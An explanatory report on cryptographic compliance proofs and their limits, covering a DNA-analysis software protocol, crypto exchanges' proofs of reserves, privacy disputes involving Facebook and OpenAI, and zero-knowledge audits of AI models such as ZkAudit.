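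The protocol does not protect against a mistake in *A* itself. Even if *A* is flawed, the signature is valid, *A*(*D*) equals *T*, and the proof passes. It would also keep passing if the regulator later changed its mind, unless the regulator withdrew its key, or had put an expiry date in the cover letter and the proof had to cover that date.

Much of the expert criticism of FST concerned the approved method. DNA tests on small samples often miss variants that are present, and FST estimated how often this happens from the amount of DNA in the sample. Defense experts called this unsound, while prosecution experts thought it adequate, though one would have preferred another measure. A proof that the laboratory ran the approved code would not help a defendant argue that the method was unsound.

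It would not establish that *D* was right, either. The data includes the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. It also includes the measured amount of DNA, which, according to testimony in the *Jones* opinion on FindLaw, has an error rate of about 30%.

### Which kind of fault it was

The function that Adams found was added after approval, so the protocol should have exposed it. But the laboratory added it to fix a fault in the approved version. Adele Mitchell, who helped develop FST, testified in *Jones* that two statistical adjustments in the original code could combine to produce a ratio below zero when the variants at a location reached 97%. The accidental deletion, which the laboratory blamed for the negative result in April 2011, was a separate fault that it had already reversed.

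Some doubt remains about the original flaw. According to the *Jones* opinion, the 97% situation had not occurred during validation, but Matthews and colleagues found it in 104 of the validation mixtures. Mitchell may have meant only that none of those mixtures gave an impossible result. Running the approved version could settle this, but as of 2019 the laboratory had not released it, so Matthews and colleagues had to imitate it by switching the function off. If the laboratory had published a commitment to the approved code in 2010, a court could at least order it to produce that exact version and check that it had done so.

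The protocol would also have required New York's regulators to have access to FST's code. They approved the program without seeing the code, so they could not have signed it. If they had signed only a general description of the method, the laboratory could have argued, as Lien did, that the description still fit the program.

If those conditions were met, the proof would have worked from the first weeks of casework. That is a large advantage, because Adams got the code only after five years and hundreds of cases. But Adams could read the whole program, and after October 2017 so could everyone else. They could measure how the function affected innocent people and debate the rest of the method.

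### The authors' warnings

One concern Bamberger and colleagues raise is that proofs can hide more than the law would. Trade secret law deliberately lets employees who change jobs take general skill and experience with them. If a firm uses proofs so that its staff never see the secret, they have less to take, and the firm gets more protection than lawmakers chose to give it. Proofs can also hide more than Caproni's protective order did, since that order silenced the defense but let its expert read everything.

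Proofs could also prevent chance discoveries and make mistakes harder to find. This is the most serious of the warnings for a program like FST, because Adams found the function only by reading the code.

 

Redacting documents by hand is slow, which encourages people to release more than they must. If producing a proof becomes easier, they may use it to withhold material they would otherwise have handed over without complaint.

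Finally, proofs are "sticky", in that an early mistake is harder to correct because the parties fix the rule and the data in advance. FST's approval took four meetings over eleven months, and the program's first fault appeared on the second day of casework. A laboratory that found such a fault in a signed program would be under pressure to keep using it while waiting for a new signature. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that users of proofs design procedures for raising an alert and reopening the commitment when something unexpected happens.

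### Their reply, and four questions

They weigh these warnings against a benefit of the same rigidity. Writing a claim that a computer can prove requires settling questions that ordinary rules leave vague. New York's regulators approved FST without saying whether it would still count as approved if the laboratory fixed a bug or recompiled the program for another operating system. Laboratory employees ended up deciding. With the protocol, the regulator would have had to decide when it chose what to sign.

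This is a good argument for precision, but it doesn't guarantee that the public will hear the debate. A regulator and a laboratory can settle an exact specification in private and seal it. Bamberger and colleagues accept that where a specification involves public policy, the process may need openness and the participation of those affected. They suggest that policymakers discuss four questions before adopting a proof:

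1. Once the proof has verified the required properties, what is the value of keeping the rest secret?
2. If the alternative is full disclosure, would a proof lose discoveries that nobody could have anticipated?
3. Is the proof worth its complexity and burden, and who should carry that burden?
4. Does the need for precision force new policy choices, and how should they be resolved?

For FST, the first question alone rules out a proof, because the secrecy wasn't worth protecting. The answer to the second is yes, because the function was a discovery of that kind. On the third, the burden would naturally fall on the laboratory and the prosecution, which held the secret.

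The fourth question was still open after the code became public. Defense lawyers had complained to the state's inspector general in September 2017 that the laboratory had changed FST without fully validating the change or reporting it to its regulators. The complaint went to the DNA Subcommittee, most of whose members had joined since it approved FST. According to testimony in the Supreme Court, Kings County, the subcommittee found no merit in the complaint and left FST in service, but did not decide whether the 97% function was a material alteration of the program it had approved.

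## Crypto exchanges' proofs of reserves

Crypto exchanges have published cryptographic compliance proofs since 2022, some of them monthly, whereas the DNA protocol is a design in an appendix. A crypto exchange is a company where customers buy, sell and store digital coins such as bitcoin. Customers who leave their coins there depend on the exchange's private ledger, which records how much it owes each of them. A proof of reserves is meant to show that the exchange holds enough coins to cover those debts, without revealing anyone's balance.

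### FTX and the rush to publish

In November 2022 FTX, an exchange once valued at $32 billion, stopped withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy. NPR (2022) reported that at least $8 billion of its customers' money had disappeared. Customers of other exchanges couldn't tell whether theirs was in the same condition. Anyone can look up the coins on a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions, but only the exchange can see its own ledger.

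Changpeng Zhao, who ran Binance, the largest exchange, called on Twitter for exchanges to adopt "Merkle-tree proof of reserves", according to Fortune (2022). Exchanges also had a commercial motive, since worried customers could leave. Customers withdrew $6 billion from Binance over three days in December 2022.

Binance published its first proof before the end of November. Jesse Powell, who ran the rival exchange Kraken, called it "pointless without liabilities" and said the tree was worthless without an auditor. Zhao insisted that there were "absolutely no negative balances involved", as quoted in Forkast's *Changpeng Zhao says Binance has ‘no negative balances involved’*, but outsiders could not yet verify this.

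### The tree of balances

Suppose an exchange has four customers, who have deposited 10, 20, 5 and 25 coins. It owes them 60 in all, and it makes its proof like this:

1. It turns each customer's account code and balance into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the entry changes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash remains. This last hash, the root, is a commitment to the whole list.
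3. It publishes the root and the total, 60, and points to the blockchain wallets that hold its coins.
4. Each customer gets the few hashes needed to connect their own entry to the root, recomputes the root and compares it with the published one.

If the root hash a customer computes matches the one the exchange published, the customer's balance is in the tree. Even with a million customers, each needs only about 20 hashes for this check, because every level of the tree has half as many entries as the one below.

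*LPOR* (2026), a paper on the limits of these proofs, points out that outsiders cannot work out the total from the root in this plain version. The exchange could invent a fifth customer with a balance of −20 and announce that it owes only 40, and the four real customers would still find their entries in the tree. *SNARKed Merkle Sum Tree*, a post on a research forum, describes a variant that attaches a subtotal to every join, so that customers can follow the addition up to the root. But the first customer then learns that a neighbor has 20 coins.

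Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, suggested a solution to both problems in a November 2022 post, which ChainCatcher republished in translation. The exchange adds a zero-knowledge proof that no balance in the tree is negative and that the balances sum to the published total. Customers can still check their own entries but cannot see anyone else's. Binance released a system of this kind on February 10, 2023. Hacken's *Binance PoS tech assesment* (2023), an outside review of the code, reports that the system deals with negative balances in fake accounts.

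Binance also lends to its customers, so someone who deposits bitcoin and borrows dollars against it has a legitimate negative dollar balance, as Binance had noted in AAP's *Binance launches next phase of user transparency updates*. The program therefore checks that each customer's total net balance isn't negative, as Binance explains in its technical account.

An exchange can still leave out customers it expects never to check. If it omits *m* customers, and each checks independently with probability *q*, the chance that nobody notices is (1 − *q*)^*m*. When one customer in a hundred checks, an exchange that omits 100 accounts has a 37% chance of going unnoticed, and one that omits 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Detection is less likely if the exchange picks abandoned accounts. A customer who does find an entry missing also has to convince everyone else that the complaint is genuine.

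### A loan of 50

Now suppose the same exchange has lost 50 of its customers' 60 coins on bad investments. Shortly before the date of the proof, it secretly borrows 50 coins, so its wallets hold 60 again. Every proof passes, because all four customers find their balances in the tree, none of the balances is negative, and they add up to 60, the number of coins in the wallets.

The exchange owes 60 coins to its customers and 50 to the lender, a total of 110, but has assets of only 60. If it went bankrupt that day and all its creditors ranked equally, customers would get back about 55% of their money. If the lender had taken the coins as collateral, it would collect its 50 first and leave the customers 10, or about 17% of what they were owed.

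The exchange's cryptographic proof is valid, and the coins in its wallets do cover the balances in its tree. But customers also infer that the exchange can pay what it owes, which is false here. Even Chainlink, a company in the business, cautions in *Exploring Proof of Solvency and Liability Verification Systems* that such proofs don't show whether an exchange has other debts, who gets paid first in a bankruptcy, or whether the reserves are also collateral for something else.

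Adding lenders to the tree doesn't work very well. Customers look for their entries because they stand to lose money if they are missing, but a lender who has agreed to keep a loan quiet will not complain about being left out. More frequent proofs help somewhat, because the exchange has to keep borrowing and paying interest. Exchanges also couldn't pass the same coins around if they all published at the same moment. Neither measure exposes a loan that the exchange keeps outstanding between proofs, though an auditor who can read its contracts and write to its banks might find one.

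### What the accountants said

Mazars, an international accounting firm, wrote reports on reserves for Binance, Crypto.com and others. On December 16, 2022, it suspended work for all its crypto clients. According to NPR, Mazars said the public didn't understand how limited the reports were. The reports gave the results of agreed procedures at one moment in the past, and were not "either an assurance or an audit opinion".

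Mazars had reason to worry that the public would misunderstand its reports. Binance itself had called the exercise an audit when it announced its first proof. In February 2023, two months after Mazars had said that its reports were not audits, Fortune (2023) still described the firm's work on Binance's bitcoin as an audit.

Binance approached several firms about a replacement, including the four largest, and all of them refused, a spokesperson said. On February 8 Fortune reported that Binance had put off a full audit of its balance sheet, blaming the limitations of the accounting industry. Two days later Binance released its zero-knowledge proof. If no large firm would do the audit, the proof didn't replace one that customers could otherwise have had, but they had good reason to wonder why all those firms had refused.

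In March 2023, staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, advised "extreme caution" about proof-of-reserves reports. The PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), which gives the staff's views and is not a rule, warns that investors would not know from such a report if an exchange had borrowed the assets. The staff added that in an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, which Mazars had used, the exchange's managers decide what the accountant will check. Managers also decide whether to publish the result, so they can withhold one they dislike.

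The staff also complained that the reports probably left out liabilities. This complaint applies less to a zero-knowledge proof like Binance's, which is designed to establish the total that the exchange owes its customers, but the objection about borrowed coins still applies fully.

### Binance pleads guilty

On November 21, 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its CEO, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and resigned. According to the Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, the company had no effective program against money laundering, had failed to register as a money transmitter, and had violated US sanctions. It had never filed a suspicious activity report. Between January 2018 and May 2022, it caused more than $898 million in trades between users in the United States and users in Iran.

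The plea concerned conduct that the proof of reserves did not cover, most of it from before Binance had published any proof. The plea is therefore not evidence that the proof was false or that coins were missing, and a customer who studied the proof would have learned nothing about the crimes. Anyone who took the proof as a sign that Binance obeyed the law made a much weaker inference than the customers in the loan example.

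Prosecutors had Binance's internal messages, including one in which a compliance employee joked about putting up a banner to attract people with drug money to launder. A program that adds up balances would not detect such a message. As part of the settlement, Binance accepted three years of outside examination by an independent compliance monitor, which reports to the government and not to customers.

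### The rules in 2026

Most of the large exchanges kept publishing proofs of reserves. OKX had completed 45 monthly proofs in a row by July 2026, and Binance, Bybit and Kraken also publish regularly, according to *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* (Wise, 2026). Crypto.com's only proof covering the whole platform dates from December 9, 2022, a week before Mazars suspended its crypto work. Crypto.com still says on its website that it is working with Mazars on further verifications and that it fully backs all customer assets.

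In the United States, a federal duty to publish proofs of reserves is at an early stage. On October 5, 2026, weeks after Congress failed to advance a broader crypto law, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed a new class of regulated exchange. Exchanges that let customers trade with borrowed money could opt in and would then have a "proof of reserves" obligation, according to Lang and Shakil's *US commodities regulator proposes new federal crypto oversight rules* (2026). Exchanges that offer only ordinary purchases could stay under state licenses, according to International Business Times' *CFTC Moves To Bring More Crypto Trading Under Federal Oversight* (2026), and so would not have this obligation.

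News reports described proposed rules, but WilmerHale's *CFTC Seeks Input on Crypto Asset Regulatory Framework* (2026) notes that the CFTC's document contains no rule text, which would come at a later stage. The CFTC therefore hasn't yet defined what an exchange must prove, which is the most important part of any rule. It is taking comments until December 14, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026), so commenters can still raise the problem of the loan of 50.

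South Korea has gone further, after an accident at the exchange Bithumb. On February 6, 2026, Bithumb ran a promotion for 695 customers and mistakenly paid out in bitcoin instead of won, the national currency. Financial News (2026) reported that it credited about 620,000 bitcoin, which is nearly 3% of the bitcoin that can ever exist. Bithumb took 20 minutes to notice the error.

Regulators then inspected the five main exchanges. Three compared their ledgers with their wallets only once every 24 hours, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). Accounting firms verified holdings every quarter, but the exchanges disclosed little about the results. The commission announced in April that it would require exchanges to compare ledgers with wallets every five minutes, halt trading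 automatically after a large mismatch, undergo outside verification every month, and publish the amounts of each coin in their wallets and on their ledgers.

A comparison every five minutes would catch a mistake like Bithumb's and stop an exchange from passing by borrowing coins for a day. But an exchange with a long-term secret loan would still pass every time, because the check compares only wallets and ledger. The Korean authorities can at least send in inspectors, who found the slow comparisons.

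### What customers gained

Despite these faults, the proofs were useful to customers. Before November 2022, most customers had only their exchange's own assurances, and FTX's turned out to be false. With a proof, customers could confirm that the exchange had counted their balances without having to show those balances to anyone. This secrecy mainly protects account holders. The exchange could keep the loan of 50 secret because nobody had asked about it, not because the cryptography hid it.

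The method was also public, and critics improved it. Powell criticized the first Binance proof in November, and by February Binance had a version that ruled out the fake negative accounts. Regular publication also makes it noticeable when an exchange stops. In November 2026, Alex Thorn of the crypto company Galaxy could embarrass Crypto.com by pointing out that it had stopped publishing proofs. This would not have been news if its rivals had never started publishing them.

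As with proofs of reserves, people would infer more from an AI developer's proof than it establishes. An exchange's customer wants to know whether they will get their money back, but the proof shows only that two totals matched on a certain day. Similarly, a regulator trying to find out whether a model is safe would learn only that one file gave at least 950 correct answers, which may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. The name of the proof can add to the misunderstanding. "Proof of reserves" sounds a lot like proof of solvency, and a developer that advertised a "proof of safety" would invite the same mistake.

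The customers' check is much harder to copy for AI. Exchange customers already know their own balances and have a reason to look for them in the tree. The exchange's coins are also on a public blockchain. A model's users have no independent record of its test scores. Authors come closest, since they could search a committed list of training data for their own books. But an author who finds nothing can't tell whether the developer never used the book or just left it off the list.

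## User privacy as a reason to refuse outsiders: Facebook and OpenAI

Crypto exchanges hide customers' balances from one another without controversy, but Facebook and OpenAI have cited users' privacy when refusing researchers and litigants who wanted to examine the companies themselves. Both the users and the company had something to lose in each dispute, so a refusal alone doesn't show whom the company was protecting. It helps to ask whether the outsiders could have answered their questions without anyone's personal data.

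### A browser tool for political ads

In September 2020, two months before the US presidential election, researchers at New York University launched the Ad Observatory to study how political advertisers target people on Facebook. They asked more than 6,500 volunteers to install a browser extension, according to Whitford's *Facebook Disables NYU Research Accounts*. The extension copied the ads Facebook showed each volunteer and Facebook's explanations for showing them. Facebook's own public library of political ads contained only those the company had identified as political, so the volunteers' copies could reveal political ads it had missed.

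On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of two of the researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, and, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts*, that of a lead engineer on the project. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Facebook product director Clark (2021) wrote that the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and other information, some of it not public and some of it about people who had never installed the extension. Clark added that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order".

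The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had imposed that order as part of a $5 billion settlement after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app collected data about its users' friends without the friends' consent. Facebook therefore had good reason to worry about research tools that get one person's consent but also collect data about others.

The NYU extension does not seem to have worked that way. In a commentary quoted in NYU Tandon's *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts*, Edelson and McCoy wrote that they identified only advertisers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had recommended the extension, found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends, according to Geek News Central's *FTC Pushes Back Against Facebook’s Removal of NYC Ad Observatory* (2021). Both sides could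 be right if the people who hadn't consented were advertisers, who also have usernames and profiles. Someone who pays to show strangers a political message has a weak claim to keep it private, although a person who buys one ad for a local cause might disagree.

Two days after the suspension, Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Levine explained that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that Facebook would have learned this if it had asked. He hoped that the company was not invoking privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". By then, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook had told Wired that the extension violated the company's own terms, written in response to the order, rather than the order itself.

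Facebook had offered the researchers a different dataset, on the targeting of ads from the 2020 election, which they could use on its own research platform. Clark called it more comprehensive than their own data and noted that they had declined it. It may well have been better for studying the ads it contained, but it would presumably have left out any ad that Facebook had failed to recognize as political. The researchers needed data from outside Facebook to check the company's records.

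Protecting users here did not require advanced cryptography. The extension's code was public, so Facebook could see exactly what it collected, and the two sides could have agreed on a filter to delete all names except those of advertisers.

### The missing half of Facebook's American users

Social Science One, a program set up in 2018, gave approved academics data that Facebook had prepared for them. Its first dataset covered links shared on Facebook between January 2017 and July 2019, with counts of how many users viewed, clicked and shared each one. It eventually held 42 trillion numbers, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

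Facebook protected individuals with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published counts so that nobody can work out from them what one person did. In the standard definition, *D* and *D*′ are two versions of the raw data that differ by one person's record, and *M* is the procedure that turns raw data into published numbers. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

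Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The number *ε* sets how strict the definition is. If *ε* is 0.1, adding or removing one person's data makes any result at most about 11% more likely. Facebook used a variant of this definition.

The noise makes small groups hard to study. Suppose Facebook adds noise with a standard deviation of 40 to every count of clicks. This barely changes a count of 10,000, but if 20 women over 65 clicked on a link in a given month, the noise is typically larger than the count. Researchers can recover some accuracy by adding up many rows, because the errors partly cancel. Over 10,000 such rows, the true total is 200,000 and the typical error is 40 × √10,000 = 4,000, or 2%. Researchers can therefore measure broad patterns, but they need special statistical methods because the noise also makes relationships between variables look weaker than they are.

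Another restriction distorted the results more. The dataset included only links that at least 100 users had shared publicly, which kept private links out. In *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen's research team reports that this threshold inflated fake news's share of clicks by as much as four times. People are more likely to publicly share a link they view if it is fake news, so fake news links were more likely to pass the threshold.

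Researchers knew about the noise and the threshold and could allow for them, but nobody had told them that about half of Facebook's US users were missing. Academics had used the data for two years when The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (September 2021) revealed that it included only Americans who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. The missing users were probably less polarized than the rest, so studies of political misinformation had left out the people likely to matter most as a comparison.

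Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular content. In posts collected by Twitchy, the Times reporter Davey Alba identified these figures as a report on the first quarter of 2021 that Facebook had shelved. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* describes them as information released in August. Both descriptions fit because Facebook published the shelved report that August, after the Times had obtained a copy.

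Facebook apologized and blamed a technical error. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor and former co-chair of the group, called it "a fundamental breach of promises", and one researcher worried that doctoral students might not get their degrees. Allen's team, however, was able to repeat its analysis with corrected data. It got the same results as Facebook's own analysts and still found that the threshold made fake news look more common than it was.

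Differential privacy did not cause the omission, but it prevented users from finding it by checking whether they were in the dataset, the way customers of a crypto exchange can check for their own balance in the tree. The noise exists to make any one person's presence undetectable. A compliance proof would not have helped either. Facebook could have proved that it had added the right noise to a committed table even with half the country missing from the table, so finding the omission required a total from another source.

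Giglietto's other source also came from Facebook, but The Markup, a news organization, collected its own data from a panel of volunteers who let it record what Facebook showed them. *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) used data from 1,315 of them to check a later edition of the popular-content report. Facebook had ranked websites by how many people saw them. The Markup instead counted how often each site appeared, and found that many sensationalist sites appeared more often than mainstream news. Its panel was tiny compared with Facebook's 220 million US users, but The Markup could choose what to count.

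### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Several other news publishers also sued, and a federal court in Manhattan handles the cases together. The publishers claim, among other things, that ChatGPT repeats their articles word for word or summarizes them closely. The best evidence would be the records of ChatGPT's answers to its users, which only OpenAI has.

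In May 2024 the publishers asked for conversations related to their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search its compressed archive, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that these were randomly selected from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded chats from business or education customers. The publishers then wanted the whole sample, but OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations.

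In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers in *Order*. OpenAI (2025) appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and made a serious case for its users' privacy. OpenAI was removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from the conversations, but what users say about their finances or immigration status is still private, and the details may identify them. In 2006 AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters tracked one of them down.

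Under the court's protective order, the publishers' lawyers and experts could read the conversations but could use them only in limited ways. The users were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had let the Times withhold its employees' chats with a tool built on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI proposed a less intrusive method. A program would look for search terms and for runs of consecutive words ("n-grams") from the publishers' articles, and OpenAI would hand over the conversations that matched. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, classifiers (programs that sort conversations by type) would count how people use ChatGPT without anyone reading the text. OpenAI had already published a study of a million messages in which no researcher saw what the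 users wrote.

In a letter to Wang, the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2025) in court, dismissed the privacy concern as "simply a pretext". Wang held that the whole sample was relevant because OpenAI's main defense, fair use (the rule that allows some copying without permission), relies partly on the many uses of ChatGPT that have nothing to do with news. She considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order enough to protect users.

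Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome form of disclosure.

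### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI had handed over the sample in December 2025, before Stein ruled, after using an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing in January, Wang said this came to over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In a motion for sanctions that July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) complained that this version still hid many of their names and web domains. A tool that redacts names and links could do that by accident. But a newspaper's web address rarely identifies the user, so these redactions mostly helped OpenAI.

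In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may be a better place to look for copying. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI had already removed personal details from 78 million of them while arguing about the privacy of the smaller sample. They also say that an OpenAI witness admitted in April that the company could search its logs, after telling the court for two years that it couldn't. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI could have run the less intrusive search long before it proposed one.

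OpenAI denies obstructing the case. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars on disclosure, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

Deletion caused a more direct conflict between users and publishers. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise delete, including those that users had chosen to erase. OpenAI publicly fought the order as an invasion of privacy. The publishers allege that it kept deleting conversations, including more than a million selected for the sample, which it replaced with others. No privacy technology can resolve this conflict, because nobody can search a deleted conversation.

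The sample has so far shown little sign of word-for-word copying. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, reports that its expert found 24 cases in 20 million conversations, that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates, and that the longest passage was 43 words. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample because they consider it skewed. They also object to the copying of 10.8 million articles in the first place, so their wider case does not depend on the sample. According to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), Stein had not ruled on fair use by November 2, 2026.

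### Would a sealed search have been enough?

OpenAI could have published a cryptographic commitment to the sample and proved in zero knowledge that a search for matching text found 24 cases. The court would then have had the same number that OpenAI gave in its brief, without any lawyer reading users' chats. Since the publishers' own searches apparently gave similar results, a proof would have worked well for that one question.

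It would have worked poorly for the others. The search would miss a close summary that shares no long run of words with the article. The proof also would not show whether the sample was representative. The publishers argue that OpenAI's substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question, which is another way it might copy their work. They could make that argument because their expert had the data and their lawyers could question OpenAI's witness under oath.

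The publishers also had their own reason to refuse OpenAI's proposal, since agreeing on search terms would have shown OpenAI what their lawyers were looking for. An enclave might have solved both problems by running the publishers' programs without letting OpenAI see them and releasing only matching passages and totals. The two sides would still have had to agree on what could leave the enclave and who would run it.

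The publishers and OpenAI had already quarreled over a simpler form of inspection. From 2024 the publishers inspected OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI controlled, in a secure room in San Francisco, so their work depended on the company they were examining. That November they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI replies that the Times had asked for the change that caused the problem, and that no data was actually lost.

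### Europe's vetted researchers

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a regulator, not the company, decides whether academics may see a platform's internal data. The article covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It works like this:

1. Researchers apply to a national regulator and explain what data they need. Their project must concern "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or harm to children, or what the platform does about them.
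2. The regulator in the platform's home country, often Ireland, checks the applicants. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect personal data, and publish their results free of charge.
3. If they qualify, the regulator orders the platform to give them access. For sensitive data, this can mean working in a secure environment.
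4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

The regulator deals with user privacy earlier, when it checks the researchers and sets the conditions of access, so privacy is not a separate ground for objecting in the last step. The platform can still object to protect trade secrets, which are also a ground for redactions under the American AI laws, but it has to persuade the regulator before it can withhold anything.

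Researchers could not apply for internal data until October 29, 2025, three years after the Act became law, because the detailed rules were not ready. Early enforcement concerned a separate duty to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta, Facebook's owner, and TikTok had made access so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research. X's terms had barred even eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

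Article 40 might have given the NYU researchers a regulator to appeal to, but it would not have prevented the error in the Social Science One data. Vetted researchers also have to rely on the data the platform sends them, and a regulator that approves a request may not notice if half the users are missing from that data. Data collected from volunteers' browsers remains useful as a check. The news publishers could not have used Article 40 because they have a commercial interest in the answer. Academics who want to study what a chatbot tells its users can use it only if the service counts as a very large platform or search engine.

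## Zero-knowledge audits of AI models

Outsiders without access to a model or its training data can still ask the developer to run a test and prove the result. The hypothetical developer with 950 correct answers did this with a test it had agreed on with a regulator. Since 2024, researchers have built working systems that do this for small models, and one lets outsiders write the test.

### Proofs of benchmark scores

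South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) complained in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that users have to take developers' benchmark results "at face value". Some of the authors worked at EZKL, which makes software for proofs about AI models. In their design, the developer runs its model on a public set of questions and, for each answer, makes a proof that anyone can check. Every proof contains the same fingerprint of the model's weights, so readers can tell that one model gave all the answers.

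Proofs take much longer to make than to check. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one proof took 46 minutes to make and less than 3 seconds to check. Each token, or word fragment, that a language model produces needs its own proof. Even with one-token answers, proofs for 1,000 questions would take 32 days on one machine, although several machines could share the work.

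The developer also has to decide how much to publish. If it releases every answer along with its proof, readers can work out things the developer didn't set out to measure, such as whether a face recognition system with good overall accuracy does much better on white men than on everyone else. If it instead combines the proofs into a single one that reveals only the overall score, rivals can't use the answers to train an imitation, but readers can't break the score down. In the invented example, publishing every answer would have exposed the 50 wrong answers about children's drug doses, which the overall score alone would have hidden.

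South and colleagues concede that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could train a model to do well on one public benchmark and little else, then produce a valid proof of its score.

### ZkAudit step by step

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe a system called ZkAudit, which also covers the training data and lets a user supply the audit function. It works like this:

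1. The developer publishes a commitment to each item in its training data.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the items. Otherwise the developer could pick an order that secretly changes how the model treats certain inputs.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model. For each small batch of data, it proves that it updated the weights by the standard rule.
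4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. A user sends an audit function, *F*, which can be any program that takes the data and the weights as input.
6. The developer runs *F* in private and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

Anyone can check the proofs, which takes about 10 milliseconds each.

When authors search a committed list of training data for their books, the commitment alone can't show that the list is complete. ZkAudit's proof of training shows that the weights came from the listed data, so the developer can't train on an unlisted book and still produce a valid proof. The developer could list a paraphrase of the book instead, which *F* would detect only if it checked for similar text as well as exact copies. The book might also have been in the training data of the public model that the developer started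 from.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round its calculations during training, and this can make the model worse. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured the loss on three tasks with MobileNet v2, an image classifier with up to 3.5 million parameters:

| Task | Training images | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with provable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify 23 skin diseases | 15,557 | 39.0% | 38.5% |
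| Identify 102 kinds of flower | 1,020 | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Identify 196 kinds of car | 8,144 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

The loss in accuracy is small only because they rounded carefully. On a larger set of images, rounding down instead of to the nearest number lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. They estimated that a developer could prove its training for as little as $282 and stay within 1% of ordinary accuracy.

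The cost of the audits varied widely. To check whether a platform is suppressing a film, *F* compares the film's score with the scores of randomly chosen items. This located the film's rank to within 5 percentage points for $0.42, or to within 1 point for $10.59. Comparing all the flower pictures with a copyright holder's picture cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, measured how recommendations would change if the inputs or settings were different, which required training the model twice.

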